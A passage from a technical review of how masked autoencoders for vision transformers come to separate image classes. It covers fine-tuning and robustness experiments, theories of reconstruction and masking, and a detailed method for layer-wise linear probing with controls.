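Park and colleagues changed the weights more crudely, by resetting a few layers of SimMIM or MoCo v3 to random values before fine-tuning. Resetting early layers hurt SimMIM more than MoCo v3, while resetting late layers generally hurt SimMIM less than MoCo v3. They ran each case only once, but the results suggest that most of what fine-tuning uses from a masked model is in its early layers, well before the layers where classes become easy to read.

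### Fine-tuning and the last layer

Fine-tuning is a stronger intervention than MIM-Refiner because its loss uses the labels. Shekhar and colleagues repeated their multi-layer probe on a fine-tuned ViT-Base MAE. The CLS tokens of earlier layers, which had improved a linear probe on the last layer by about 2 points before fine-tuning, no longer improved it afterwards.

Fine-tuning also made the encoder's layers much more similar, by centred kernel alignment, to those of a MoCo v3 trained without labels. The attention and normalisation steps, which had differed most between the two models before fine-tuning, now matched best. The image generator also started to produce animals facing either way, so the last CLS token no longer determined left-right orientation.

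Shekhar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises class information into the final layer, but their result would look the same if fine-tuning had created new class information there. In either case, earlier layers add nothing once the last layer separates the classes as well as the encoder can. A ViT-Base trained on labels alone reaches 82.3%, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

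A more specific test would fit a linear probe to the original encoder, remove the directions the probe relies on, and then fine-tune the encoder. If fine-tuning mostly moves existing information, removing these directions should make it slower or less accurate than removing the same number of random directions.

### Hidden and blurred patches

Changing the input while keeping the weights fixed tests which parts of an image the vectors depend on. Shrivastava and colleagues got nearly identical vectors from 100 random masks of one image, which they take as evidence that the representation is largely invariant to masking.

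Averaging could produce much of that agreement by itself. Suppose the vectors are mean patch embeddings, as in the paper's other robustness tests, and that each token depends only on its own patch. Suppose also that the mean of an image's 196 tokens is as long as the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a token from it. The average of 49 random tokens then misses the full mean by about 12% of its length, because

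√( (1/49) · (147/195) ) ≈ 0.124

and two such averages have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.124²) ≈ 0.985. An encoder with no exchange between patches would thus pass the test easily. Shrivastava and colleagues give no cosine value for this experiment, and they don't state whether the encoder was the pretrained or the fine-tuned one. A comparison between images would also help, since invariance to masking says nothing about class unless different images of one class are similar too.

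Their blur and occlusion tests do have figures. They used a fine-tuned ViT-Base MAE and 50 images from each of ten classes, and compared the mean patch embedding of each damaged image with that of the clean one. These are six of the ten blur levels:

| Blur window (pixels) | Blur strength (standard deviation) | Accuracy (%) | Cosine similarity to clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 1 | 89.8 | 0.966 |
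| 5×5 | 9 | 87.4 | 0.907 |
| 7×7 | 2 | 82.6 | 0.884 |
| 7×7 | 15 | 81.2 | 0.852 |
| 11×11 | 2 | 80.8 | 0.793 |
| 11×11 | 5 | 80.8 | 0.790 |

The window's size limits how much detail the blur can remove. Once the standard deviation exceeds the window's width, the blur is close to a plain average over the window, and raising the standard deviation further changes almost nothing. Even the largest window is smaller than one 16×16 patch, so the outlines of objects remain.

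The average similarities also combine two very different groups of images. At the strongest blur, the vectors of correctly classified images had a similarity of about 0.915 to those of their clean versions, compared with about 0.289 for misclassified images. With 80.8% of images in the first group, the average comes to 0.79, as reported. Some link between vector changes and errors is unavoidable, because the classifier uses this same vector and its prediction can't change unless the vector does.

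For the occlusion test, Shrivastava and colleagues hid the patches ranked highest by attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the output. With half the patches hidden, accuracy was still high and the cosine similarity was 0.852. With 90% hidden, accuracy fell to 60.8% and the similarity to 0.665. They infer that the model can recognise an object from whatever patches remain. The test needs a comparison with randomly hidden patches, because if the rollout ranks patches poorly, the test is little harder than the masking used in the MAE's pretraining.

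Both tests provide little evidence about structure that forms without labels, because this encoder had already learned the classes during fine-tuning. There was also no ViT trained only on labels to compare it with, so the robustness could come from pretraining, the labels or both.

Park and colleagues altered the images given to frozen encoders, which is more relevant here, although their masked model was SimMIM rather than MAE. They fitted linear probes to SimMIM and MoCo v3 and tested them on Stylized ImageNet, which keeps the shapes in a photograph but replaces its textures. The SimMIM probe relied more on texture, and the MoCo v3 probe relied more on shape. High-frequency noise, which destroys fine detail, also lowered SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo v3's. After fine-tuning, the differences between the two models were much smaller. A fine-tuned encoder can therefore be a poor guide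 to how the pretrained one responds to damaged images, and the fine-tuned MAE's stability under blur may not extend to its features before fine-tuning.

### Mixing two images

Zhang and Shen (2022), in *i-MAE*, changed the input more radically, by blending two photographs pixel by pixel:

I_m = α·I₁ + (1 − α)·I₂

The encoder receives the visible patches of a blend of two photographs. Two linear layers are trained to split its output into one set of features per photograph, and a shared decoder turns these features back into pixels. The blend is uneven and the training target is the fainter photograph, since otherwise it would be ambiguous which of the two to rebuild. A second loss pulls the separated features towards those that an ordinary pretrained MAE computes from the unblended photograph.

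With half the patches hidden, the model could reconstruct a photograph that made up only 10% of a blend of two photographs. At 45%, where the two are almost equally strong, traces of the other photograph appeared in the reconstruction.

Zhang and Shen describe this as linear separability, but what they separate is two images, not two classes. Their measure is the average squared distance

M = (1/N) · Σ ‖h_s − f(I_s)‖²

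between the features h_s recovered for the fainter image and the features f(I_s) that an ordinary MAE gives for that image alone. Class labels don't appear in it. If we shuffled the labels of the whole dataset, M would stay exactly the same, while the accuracy of a linear probe for class would fall to chance. A low M means that a linear map can recover an image's own features from a blend. Two beagles could pass this test perfectly in an encoder that places beagles no closer to one another than to mosques.

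The encoder also trained on blended images, so its success doesn't show that a standard MAE would keep two images apart. Zhang and Shen also varied how many of the blends combined two images of the same class, and report that more same-class blends gave better features. This result concerns classes, but choosing the pairs requires labels, so the training is no longer label-free.

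## Theories of why reconstruction should, or should not, separate classes

These experiments show which training choices change class structure, but they don't explain why predicting pixels should produce any. An MAE minimises squared error, and the best prediction under squared error is the average of everything the hidden patches could contain, given the visible ones. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that for I-JEPA, which predicts features, minimising such a loss requires only that the encoder's output contain enough information to compute that average. The same reasoning holds for pixels.

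The loss therefore favours class information only if it helps predict the masked patches. The theories differ on how often it helps, and all of them rely on a heavily simplified MAE to make their results provable.

### Images linked by what they hide

*How Mask Matters* gives the most direct argument that reconstruction should separate classes. It describes masking as a graph in which every visible or hidden part is a node, and an edge joins two parts that come from the same masked photograph. Two visible parts that share a hidden part are two steps apart. The model has to make the same prediction from both, so training pulls their representations together, much as contrastive learning does with two views of one photograph.

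Here is a small graph with two beagles and two mosques. Each number is the probability of drawing that pair of visible and hidden parts:

```
beagle 1 (head) ----1/8---- tail ----1/4---- beagle 2 (paws)
       |
      1/8
       |
      sky
       |
      1/8
       |
mosque 1 (minaret) --1/8--- dome ----1/4---- mosque 2 (door)
```

The link between two visible parts x and x′ has the weight

A(x, x′) = Σₕ P(h) · P(x|h) · P(x′|h)

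where the sum runs over the hidden parts h. The tail has probability 3/8, and given the tail, the visible part is beagle 1 with probability 1/3 and beagle 2 with probability 2/3. The link between the beagles is therefore 3/8 · 1/3 · 2/3 = 1/12. The sky links beagle 1 to mosque 1 with a weight of 1/4 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/16. Without the sky, the two classes would form separate groups. With it, training also pulls a beagle towards a mosque, only a little less strongly.

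The central result is a lower bound on the MAE's loss:

L_MAE ≥ −½ · E[h(x)·h(x⁺)] − ε + constant

Here h(x) is the decoder's output, scaled to length 1, and x and x⁺ are a linked pair, drawn with probability proportional to the pair's weight. The term ε is the error the network would make as a plain autoencoder, which sees everything it has to reproduce. The loss can be low only if linked pairs have similar outputs.

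The bound applies to the decoder's output, but probes use the encoder's. To extend the bound to the encoder, the proof assumes that the decoder roughly preserves distances, so that encoder vectors that are far apart can't produce nearly the same pixels. The more the decoder stretches or shrinks distances, the weaker the bound becomes.

Pulling pairs together could also make all vectors identical. An MAE avoids this because a constant encoder output would leave a reconstruction error as large as the variance of the hidden patches. But the effective rank of its features fell during training, meaning that they occupied fewer directions. The study therefore proposed U-MAE, which adds a penalty on the similarity between features of unrelated images. After 200 epochs on ImageNet-1K, the penalty raised linear-probe accuracy from 55.4% to 58.5% for ViT-Base and from 62.2% to 65.8% for ViT-Large,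 while fine-tuning accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points.

The study's classification guarantee applies to U-MAE, not ordinary MAE. It bounds the classification error in terms of the U-MAE loss, the plain autoencoding error ε, and the chance that masking removes so much of an image that its class changes. The bound contains unspecified constants, so it can't predict a specific accuracy.

A more basic difficulty is that real photographs almost never share a hidden part exactly. An MAE hides 147 patches, so two hidden parts that match in every pixel and position almost certainly come from the same photograph and the same mask, and their visible parts are identical too. Taken literally, the graph of a real dataset has almost no links between different images. Links appear only if similar hidden parts count as the same, and the network determines which parts it treats as similar. The theory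 therefore assumes much of what it is meant to explain.

It still gives a plausible reason for the high mask ratio. Hiding more of the image removes details that distinguish two images of the same class, but hiding too much also makes different classes look alike. The study found that the ratio of average pixel distance within classes to that between classes was lowest at a mask ratio of about 0.7, close to the 0.75 that works best in practice. However, pixel distance is only a rough stand-in for the links in the graph.

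Without masking, the same network's linear-probe accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes dropped from 61.2% to 17.4%. This drop is hard to explain with any theory that relies only on the autoencoder's architecture.

### Hidden causes at several levels

In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) assume that an image's abstract causes, such as the kind of animal, produce more specific ones, such as the shape of its head, which in turn produce the pixels. They also assume that pixels depend on one another only through these causes.

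Kong and colleagues prove that each mask has a unique smallest set of causes that accounts for everything the visible and hidden parts of the image share. They then prove that an ideal MAE recovers this set, up to a one-to-one transformation.

Suppose that the class determines a head and a body, the head produces patches 1 and 2, and the body produces patches 3 and 4. The mask decides which cause the encoder has to find:

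| Hidden patches | Visible patches | Smallest shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | Head |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | Class |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | Head |

Suppose the head covers two patches, 1 and 2. If only one is hidden, the encoder can fill the gap from details of the head in the other. If both are hidden, it has to use the body, which shares only the class with the head. If everything except patch 1 is hidden, details of the head are again the best predictor, because they carry the most information about patch 2. The theory therefore predicts that both very light and very heavy masking produce low-level features.

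To test this, Kong and colleagues trained ViT-Base MAEs with different masking ratios. Linear-probe accuracy was 47.5% with 10% of patches hidden, 60.1% with 50%, 67.4% with 75% and 63.0% with 90%. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate ratio, as predicted, but was much closer to the peak at 90% than at 10%. Reliance on shape over texture, which they take as a sign of high-level features, followed a similar pattern. It was 0.14 at 10%, about 0.25 at the intermediate ratios and 0.20 at 90%.

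The results for different sizes of hidden square give less clear support. Accuracy was 62.6% when the squares were 8 pixels wide, 69.0% at 16 pixels and 73.3% at 32 pixels. Kong and colleagues write that accuracy falls significantly at 32 pixels, but their table shows it rising, so the table gives no evidence that squares this large reduce accuracy.

The assumptions also limit what the theory can explain about class structure. Every step from causes to pixels has to be invertible, so one could work backwards from any patch to its causes, and from those to the class. A patch of plain sky would then be enough to determine whether the photograph shows a balloon. Under these assumptions, every patch contains the class information, and the mask affects only how much other detail the encoder keeps with it. Recovery up to a one-to-one transformation also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can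 read the class, because that transformation can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

Xie and Alanwar tested the effect of mask shape more directly. They trained small ViTs on 100 ImageNet classes, hiding the same number of patches each time and changing only their arrangement. With pixels as the target, linear-probe accuracy was 52.9% for horizontal strips, 55.1% for random patches and 59.8% for four large blocks. Strips cover as much area as blocks and are just as continuous, but a model can fill them fairly well by interpolating from above and below. An encoder evidently learns more about classes when it can't fill in the hidden patches from nearby pixels.

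Across all the mask arrangements, accuracy varied by 6.8 points when the targets were pixels and by 25.1 points when they were the learned features that I-JEPA predicts. So the choice of mask affects what a pixel-predicting encoder learns, as Kong and colleagues argue, but much less than it affects I-JEPA.

### The pixels that matter most to the loss

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) gives the main argument against expecting reconstruction to separate classes. A squared error over pixels depends mostly on whatever varies most between images, such as large areas of light and dark. But telling one animal from another may depend on small details that contribute little to the error.

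In the simplest case, the encoder and decoder are both linear and nothing is masked. The best encoder with k outputs then keeps the k directions of largest pixel variance, which are the ones principal component analysis (PCA) finds. It keeps these directions whether or not they help with recognition.

Balestriero and LeCun tested how useful these directions are on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They projected all images onto a subset of directions, then trained and tested a convolutional network, ResNet9, on the result:

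| Directions kept | Share of pixel variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 90% | 45% |
| Lowest variance | 20% | 55% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap. The network did better with a fifth of the variance than with nine tenths of it. But the high-variance directions also contain a great deal of class information, since random guessing would score only 0.5%, so "uninformative" is too strong a word for them. On images without backgrounds, the directions used for reconstruction were also good for classification.

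Gradient descent makes the problem worse because it learns high-variance directions first. In a linear autoencoder that starts from small weights, the time to learn a direction is roughly inversely proportional to its variance. Balestriero and LeCun found the same order in deep autoencoders and suggest that it explains why MAEs need such long training. Linear-probe accuracy in Shin and colleagues' MAE was still rising between 800 and 1,600 epochs, which fits this explanation, though slow improvement could have other causes.

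Adding random noise to the input does not change this preference in a linear autoencoder. Suppose the autoencoder is trained to recover clean images from copies with noise of variance σ² added to every pixel. A direction of variance λ then has a score of λ²/(λ + σ²) instead of λ. The score still increases with λ, so the ranking is unchanged and the encoder keeps the same directions. Balestriero and LeCun prove that such noise therefore has no effect on classification in the linear case. Masking, however, can change the ranking. In their calculations, it improved the alignment between reconstruction and classification on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but most mask shapes worsened it on handwritten Arabic digits, where the two were already well aligned.

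Two features of a real MAE weaken the argument further. The best models predict normalised patches, so the target lacks much of the large-scale variation in brightness. The encoder also represents each visible patch with 768 numbers, so it can keep low-variance directions that a narrow linear autoencoder must drop.

### A linear MAE with three pixels

Masking changes the ranking because it penalises relying on a single patch. Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, worked this out exactly for an MAE with a linear encoder A and a linear decoder B. If the images are the rows of a matrix X and every patch has a probability m of being hidden, the average loss over all masks is

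L = ‖X − (1 − m)XAB‖² + m(1 − m)‖GAB‖²

The first term is the error of an autoencoder that receives, on average, only a share 1 − m of each pixel. The second term comes from masking and measures how much the prediction changes with the random choice of visible patches. It is large when the output depends heavily on any one patch. The matrix G contains the variances and correlations of pixels within each patch, but no correlations between patches. When m = 0, the second term disappears and the network is an ordinary autoencoder.

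A three-pixel example shows the effect. Pixels 1 and 2 always contain the same number s, which has mean 0 and variance 1, while pixel 3 contains unrelated noise with variance 2.5. Each pixel is its own patch, and the encoder can pass on only one number, so it can preserve either the shared signal s or the noise.

Without masking, keeping the noise leaves an error of 2 and keeping s leaves an error of 2.5, so the autoencoder keeps the noise. With three quarters of the pixels hidden, the best weights for each option give these losses:

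| What the encoder keeps | Autoencoder term | Masking term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in pixel 3 | 3.41 | 0.47 | 3.88 |
| Shared signal s | 3.22 | 0.48 | 3.70 |

Now the network does better to reproduce the shared signal than the noise pixel. To reduce the noise pixel's part of the first term to zero, it would have to multiply that pixel's value by 4, because the pixel is visible only a quarter of the time. That would raise the masking term to 7.5, or 3 per unit of variance reproduced. For the shared signal, it could give each of the two pixels a weight of 2. The masking term would then be 3, or 1.5 per unit, which is half as much because two pixels carry the same signal.

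With these numbers, the selected feature changes once m exceeds 0.4. Bisulco and colleagues conclude that an MAE selects features shared by several patches, whereas an autoencoder selects those with the most variance.

If pixels are correlated only within patches, the linear MAE finds the same solution as an autoencoder, because its loss covers the whole image and copying visible pixels still reduces it. A standard MAE computes its loss only on hidden patches, so it would have nothing to learn in this case.

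Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, analyse the loss on hidden pixels only. If the encoder keeps one direction r, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, they show that the loss rewards it by these amounts:

- **Without masking:** rᵀΣr
- **With masking:** ρ(1 − ρ) · rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

Here ρ is the mask ratio, and diag Σ contains only the variances of the individual pixels. Masking removes these variances from the reward because a hidden pixel can't be used to predict itself. In the three-pixel example, the reward without masking is 2.5 for the noise and 2 for the shared signal. With masking, it is 0 for the noise and ρ(1 − ρ) for the shared signal, so the shared signal has the higher reward at every mask ratio.

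Medina Moreira and colleagues prove a general version for data with one shared signal and noise whose strength differs between pixels. If the ratio of images to pixels is high enough, the linear MAE recovers part of the signal. Under certain conditions on the noise, PCA recovers none of it, even at a much higher ratio. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, they calculate that masking should give no advantage.

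This partly answers Balestriero and LeCun's objection. Masking stops noise from dominating just because it varies a lot, but a signal shared between patches may be unrelated to the class. Bisulco and colleagues also tried their linear MAE on a ring of 32 values in which neighbours were the most similar. The encoder gave the largest weights to values at the edges of patches, because those best predict the next patch. On photographs, the same weighting would favour lines and colours that continue across a boundary. For this reason, Kong and colleagues suggest leaving pixels near the boundary out of the loss.

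### Equal reconstruction error, different accuracy

If recognition depends on details that hardly affect reconstruction error, two encoders could reconstruct equally well while one separates classes much better than the other. Balestriero and LeCun found such pairs by training convolutional autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, some with an additional classification loss. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

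*The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, Ghandikota's senior thesis at Brown University, supervised by Balestriero, extended this to MAEs by combining the pixel-variance argument with a second one about the decoder. The decoder responds weakly to changes in some directions of the encoder's output, so those changes barely affect the predicted pixels. A probe may respond strongly to the same changes, so its accuracy can change while the reconstruction error barely does.

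Ghandikota trained 586 MAEs on the same ten classes, with two sizes of encoder and five decoders. Among models with similar reconstruction error, linear-probe accuracy differed by 55 to 65 points. However, these models were not ordinary MAEs. Ghandikota trained them on

L = L_reconstruction + α · L_labels

with α between −1 and 1, and most of the spread comes from α. With clearly positive values, accuracy reached 73–75%. With negative values, which push the encoder away from the labels, it was 9–11%. With α = 0, the only setting that corresponds to an MAE, it was also 9–11%, about the same as guessing.

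Chance-level accuracy for an ordinary MAE is suspicious. The label loss comes from a linear classifier trained together with the encoder. If the thesis took its accuracies from that classifier, they would be at chance when α = 0 because the classifier had not been trained on the labels. This would also explain why accuracy jumps as soon as α becomes slightly positive. The optimiser, Adam, largely cancels out the size of a gradient, so even a tiny α would train the classifier at nearly full speed. The thesis instead attributes the jump to a sudden change in which directions the encoder tends to encode. Training a new probe on each frozen encoder would decide between the two explanations.

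So the results don't show how much ordinary MAEs differ when they have the same error. The thesis's exact formula for a "linear MAE" doesn't show this either, because it applies to reconstruction without a mask.

Better evidence comes from small MAEs that Bisulco and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Adding decoder layers kept lowering the reconstruction error, but linear-probe accuracy was best with only two to four. Hiding fewer patches also lowered the error, which is unsurprising because it makes the task easier, but it didn't consistently improve accuracy. Falling reconstruction error is therefore a poor sign of growing class structure.

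### What attention learns under each loss

Huang and colleagues ask the narrower question of where attention goes under a masked loss and under a contrastive loss. In their theory, every image belongs to one of several clusters, and each cluster divides its images into areas. All patches in an area show the same feature at the same strength. One "global" area is much larger than the "local" ones, as when an animal fills most of a photograph and a few leaves fill a corner.

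They prove that under the masked loss, a hidden patch ends up attending almost entirely to visible patches from its own area. Under the contrastive loss, every patch attends to the global area, because that is enough to match two views of the image.

Learning to reconstruct a masked leaf patch can take two stages. Suppose that 100 of the image's 196 patches show the animal and 10 show leaves. Attention starts uniform, so the masked patch places about half its attention on the animal and 5% on leaves. Training first reduces the attention to the animal, and only then increases the attention to the leaves. The contrastive loss creates no comparable pressure to correct the initial imbalance.

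This agrees with the more varied attention that studies have measured in MAEs, but it doesn't explain class structure, for two reasons. First, the theorem describes how hidden patches attend, and an MAE's encoder never processes hidden patches. The theorem's single attention layer is closer to an MAE's decoder, or to SimMIM's encoder. Second, the features of different clusters are already perpendicular before any training, so a linear probe could identify the cluster from the average of the raw patches, as long as the features' strengths are above zero.

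*A Survey on Masked Autoencoder for Self-supervised Learning in Vision and Beyond* (2022) reports a more optimistic theorem, that in autoencoders made of convolutional networks with one or two layers, the encoder captures all the features in its training data that distinguish classes. Such networks are too shallow to show how classes separate over twelve layers.

### When a class helps to predict pixels

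None of these theories gives the labels any role in training, so an MAE may have nothing to gain from representing a class. In the earlier example of four clouds of points that a linear probe couldn't separate, the product of two coordinates was 1 for class A and −1 for class B. If the two coordinates are two patches, together they determine the class. But seeing one patch doesn't help to predict the other, which is 1 or −1 equally often, so representing the class wouldn't reduce the loss.

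Suppose the images also have a third patch, which shows the background and has the value 1 for class A and −1 for class B. Its value always equals the product of the first two, so an MAE given those two can predict the third perfectly by multiplying them. That product is also the class label. The class is now useful for reconstruction because it matches a regularity in the images. Any other division of the same images into two groups would remain useless unless it also matched a regularity.

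A linear MAE would still learn nothing here, since no two of the three patches are correlated. Bisulco and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their theory, which covers only relations between pairs of pixels, while a deep network can use more complicated ones.

The same reasoning suggests which classes an MAE should separate poorly. Suppose two bird species differ only in the colour of the beak, which fits into one patch, and nothing else in the photograph is related to that colour. The MAE can't predict the colour when the beak is masked, and the colour doesn't help it predict anything else when the beak is visible. The loss therefore doesn't train the encoder to preserve the colour, though a probe might still find it because it was in the input. If a species has the same pattern on both wings, however, representing the pattern from one wing helps to reconstruct the other, so the loss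 encourages the encoder to represent it.

### Predictions about depth

In the example with the background, the network has to multiply the first two patches somewhere between input and output. The encoder could do this in any layer, or it could pass both numbers to the decoder, which would multiply them. The loss would be the same, but a linear probe on the encoder would score 100% if the encoder did the multiplication and no better than 75% if the decoder did.

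The theories leave this choice open, because they treat the encoder as a single function or a single layer. Their tested predictions concern other matters:

| Account | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *How Mask Matters* | A mask ratio near 70% suits classification best | Linear probes do best at about 75% |
| Kong and colleagues | Very light and very heavy masking both give low-level features | Clear for light masking, weaker for heavy |
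| Balestriero and LeCun | Features for recognition come late in training | Seen in unmasked autoencoders; MAEs do improve slowly |
| Bisulco and colleagues | Larger patches and higher mask ratios make predictions depend on more distant pixels | In small ViTs, clear for patch size, much weaker for mask ratio |
| Medina Moreira and colleagues | Drawing a new mask each time improves the features | True for ViT-Base without cropping and flipping; a much smaller gain with them |
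| Huang and colleagues | Patches attend to different areas under a masked loss | Seen in the last layer of an MAE |

In Balestriero and LeCun's argument, "late" means late in training, not in the later layers. The levels in Kong and colleagues' theory are levels of causes in the world, so the theory would hold whether the encoder found the class in layer 3 or layer 12. The increase in separability that Shrivastava and colleagues observed in the final layers is compatible with both theories but doesn't confirm either.

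The graph account comes closest to making a claim about depth, because it assumes that the decoder roughly preserves distances. If k-NN accuracy declines in the late layers of the largest MAEs because those layers turn features into pixels, the decoder, which continues this conversion, probably doesn't preserve distances well. The assumption would then be least convincing in the models where the decline is strongest. None of these theories predicts the decline.

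## How to run a layer-wise probe, and what its result can show

Theory doesn't predict the layer at which an MAE's classes separate, so it has to be measured. A single computer is enough to do this for a ViT-Base, but some choices in the procedure can shift the apparent peak in class separation or create a false one.

### The question and the input

The question "Where does class structure form?" is too vague to test with a probe until it specifies the token, input, classifier and images. For example, at which layer does a linear classifier most accurately predict the ImageNet class from the mean patch embedding of a complete photograph? Using the CLS token or a k-NN probe instead changes the question and may change the answer. Writing the question down before the first run helps researchers avoid reporting whichever combination gives the clearest curve.

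Probing with complete photographs matches how people use the encoder after pretraining. Masked photographs, with 49 visible patches, suit questions about what the encoder does during reconstruction. One random mask may hide most of the object, so masked probing needs several masks per photograph. Every layer should get the same masks, because differences between layers may otherwise come from differences in which patches are visible.

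### What to save at each layer

Researchers usually save the running sum at the end of each layer, although vectors from inside a layer sometimes work better. The vectors to save are the CLS token, the mean patch embedding and a selection of single patches, either at fixed positions or on the object as marked by hand-drawn outlines. If a selective probe picks the patches, it should learn its weights from training images only.

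The encoder in He et al. ends with layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each token to a common spread. A script that takes the encoder's output therefore gets layer 12, the last layer, after this step and layers 1 to 11 without it. The rescaling differs from token to token, so a linear probe can't reproduce it, and layer 12 gains a non-linear step that the other layers lack. Saving layer 12 before the normalisation, or applying the same normalisation to every layer, makes the comparison fair.

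At two bytes per number, all tokens of 50,000 images take up

50,000 images × 12 layers × 197 tokens × 768 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 182 GB

Pooled vectors need far less space:

| Saved at each of the 12 layers | 50,000 images | 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled vector | 0.9 GB | 24 GB |
| CLS token, mean patch embedding and 16 patches | 17 GB | 425 GB |
| All 197 tokens | 182 GB | 4.7 TB |

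An attentive probe needs the features of every patch, so saving them for the whole ImageNet training set is impractical for most people. The alternative is to attach one probe to each of the frozen encoder's 12 layers and train them all while the images pass through. The probes share no weights, so they don't affect one another.

Two-byte numbers also round coarsely. In the common half-precision format, neighbouring values between 256 and 512 are 0.25 apart. If one dimension is near 300 in every image and differs between classes by only 0.1, rounding can erase the difference. A ViT-Large MAE has a dimension that is uniformly large across tokens, so it is safer to subtract a fixed mean vector before saving, or to use four bytes.

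### Splitting the images

All tokens, crops and masked versions of a photograph belong on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, the probe can score well by recognising individual photographs.

ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. One workable plan is to train the probe on the training images, choose settings and layers using 25 validation images per class, and compute the final score on the other 25. Many studies make these choices on part of the training set instead, which is less suitable here because the MAE was pretrained to reconstruct those images and may represent them a little differently from new ones.

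### Putting the features on one scale

An MAE's dimensions differ greatly in spread, which slows down the training of a linear probe. He and colleagues therefore put batch normalisation between the frozen encoder and the classifier. It replaces each feature hⱼ with

ĥⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over a batch of images. They left out the learned scale and shift that usually follow. The probe stays linear, because after training the classifier can absorb the step:

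Σⱼ wⱼ(hⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ + b = Σⱼ (wⱼ/σⱼ)hⱼ + (b − Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ/σⱼ)

The benefit is faster learning. If two equally informative features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the second needs a weight 100 times as large to have the same effect, but its gradient is one hundredth the size. With a shared learning rate, its weight therefore takes about 10,000 times as many steps to reach the size it needs.

He and colleagues used the normalisation so that different models could share one learning rate. It is useful across layers for the same reason, because token vectors tend to have larger norms in deeper layers. Without normalisation, a probe with a fixed learning rate trains at a different speed on each layer, and the accuracy curve partly reflects those differences in speed.

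*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 encoders with and without normalised features. Normalisation made no significant difference to some encoders but greatly helped others, especially masked models. Linear and k-NN probes on normalised features ranked the encoders in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.99).

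Normalisation changes what a k-NN probe measures, because it changes the distances between images and therefore which ones are neighbours. k-NN accuracy is worth reporting both with and without it. The raw accuracy reflects how the layer arranges images, and comparing it with the normalised accuracy shows how much that arrangement depends on a few high-variance dimensions. The means and standard deviations used to normalise should be computed separately for each layer, from the training images only.

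### Training and comparing the probes

Least squares with a penalty is the easiest way to treat all layers equally. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) used it to probe the layers of supervised ViTs. The solution is

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀY

where each row of H is one image's normalised vector, each row of Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no learning rate and no decision about when to stop. The matrices HᵀH and HᵀY are sums over images, so a program can build them up as the images pass through, without saving any vectors.

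Logistic regression is closer to the linear probes in most MAE papers. Odonnat and colleagues used it on standardised features. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their classifier for 90 epochs with random crops and no weight decay, and found that regularisation generally hurt linear probing. Saved vectors come from one fixed crop, so a probe on them won't exactly reproduce the published 68.0% for ViT-Base. A last-layer score of 50% would still suggest a mistake worth finding before comparing layers.

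Every layer should get the same range of settings and the same number of attempts, and its probe should use the best value found for that layer. If the best value for one layer lies at the edge of the range, the range should be widened for all of them.

The layer with the highest test accuracy ranks first partly by luck, so its measured accuracy tends to be too high. If all 12 layers had a true accuracy of 65% and the test set had 5,000 images, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. With independent errors, the highest of the 12 would be 1.1 points too high on average. Choosing the layer on one half of the validation images and scoring it on the other half avoids this bias.

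When probes on two layers are tested on the same images, the most precise way to compare them is to count the images that only one probe classifies correctly. Suppose that, out of 25,000 images, 1,500 are classified correctly only by the layer 12 probe and 1,300 only by the layer 10 probe. Layer 12 then leads by 200 images, or 0.8 points, with a standard error of √2,800 ≈ 53 images, or 0.2 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 0.4 points and make the lead look much less certain.

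Repeating the whole procedure with different random masks, training subsets and initial probe weights shows how stable the curve is. Marks and colleagues ran selected experiments three times for this reason. These repeats test only one encoder, and an MAE pretrained from different random weights might have a different curve. Testing that requires another full pretraining run.

### Untrained encoders and raw pixels

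The most useful control is an untrained ViT-Base, randomly initialized the same way as the MAE and probed the same way. The gap between the two encoders' probe results at each layer estimates what pretraining contributed. Without this control, a researcher can easily credit pretraining with structure that comes from the architecture or the probe.

Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, show how large that mistake can be. They compared trained and untrained networks at four depths each. On ImageNet, k-NN accuracy rose with depth in every kind of model except the untrained ones, so the rise there comes from training. A microscopy benchmark tested whether networks place images of cells close together when the genes disabled in them have related functions. But on this benchmark, untrained ViTs did about as well as both ViTs trained on photographs and OpenPhenom,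 an MAE trained on cell images. The trained and untrained ViTs even ranked the gene pairs similarly.

Two larger MAEs, trained on private collections of cell images, reached about 1.5 times the recall of the other models on this benchmark. The benchmark can therefore detect learning, but a score means little without an untrained network's score for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also reports that many methods, including probing, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

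A probe on raw pixels can detect class cues that are simple enough to use without a network. Svatko and colleagues used the mean, standard deviation and skewness of each colour channel, which gives nine numbers for an RGB photograph. For an MAE, a 16×16-pixel colour thumbnail is a good addition. It has 768 numbers, as many as a token, so its probe has the same number of weights as a probe on a token. If layer 1 scores no better than the thumbnail, the layer's class information may be little more than the layout of colours.

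### Shuffled labels

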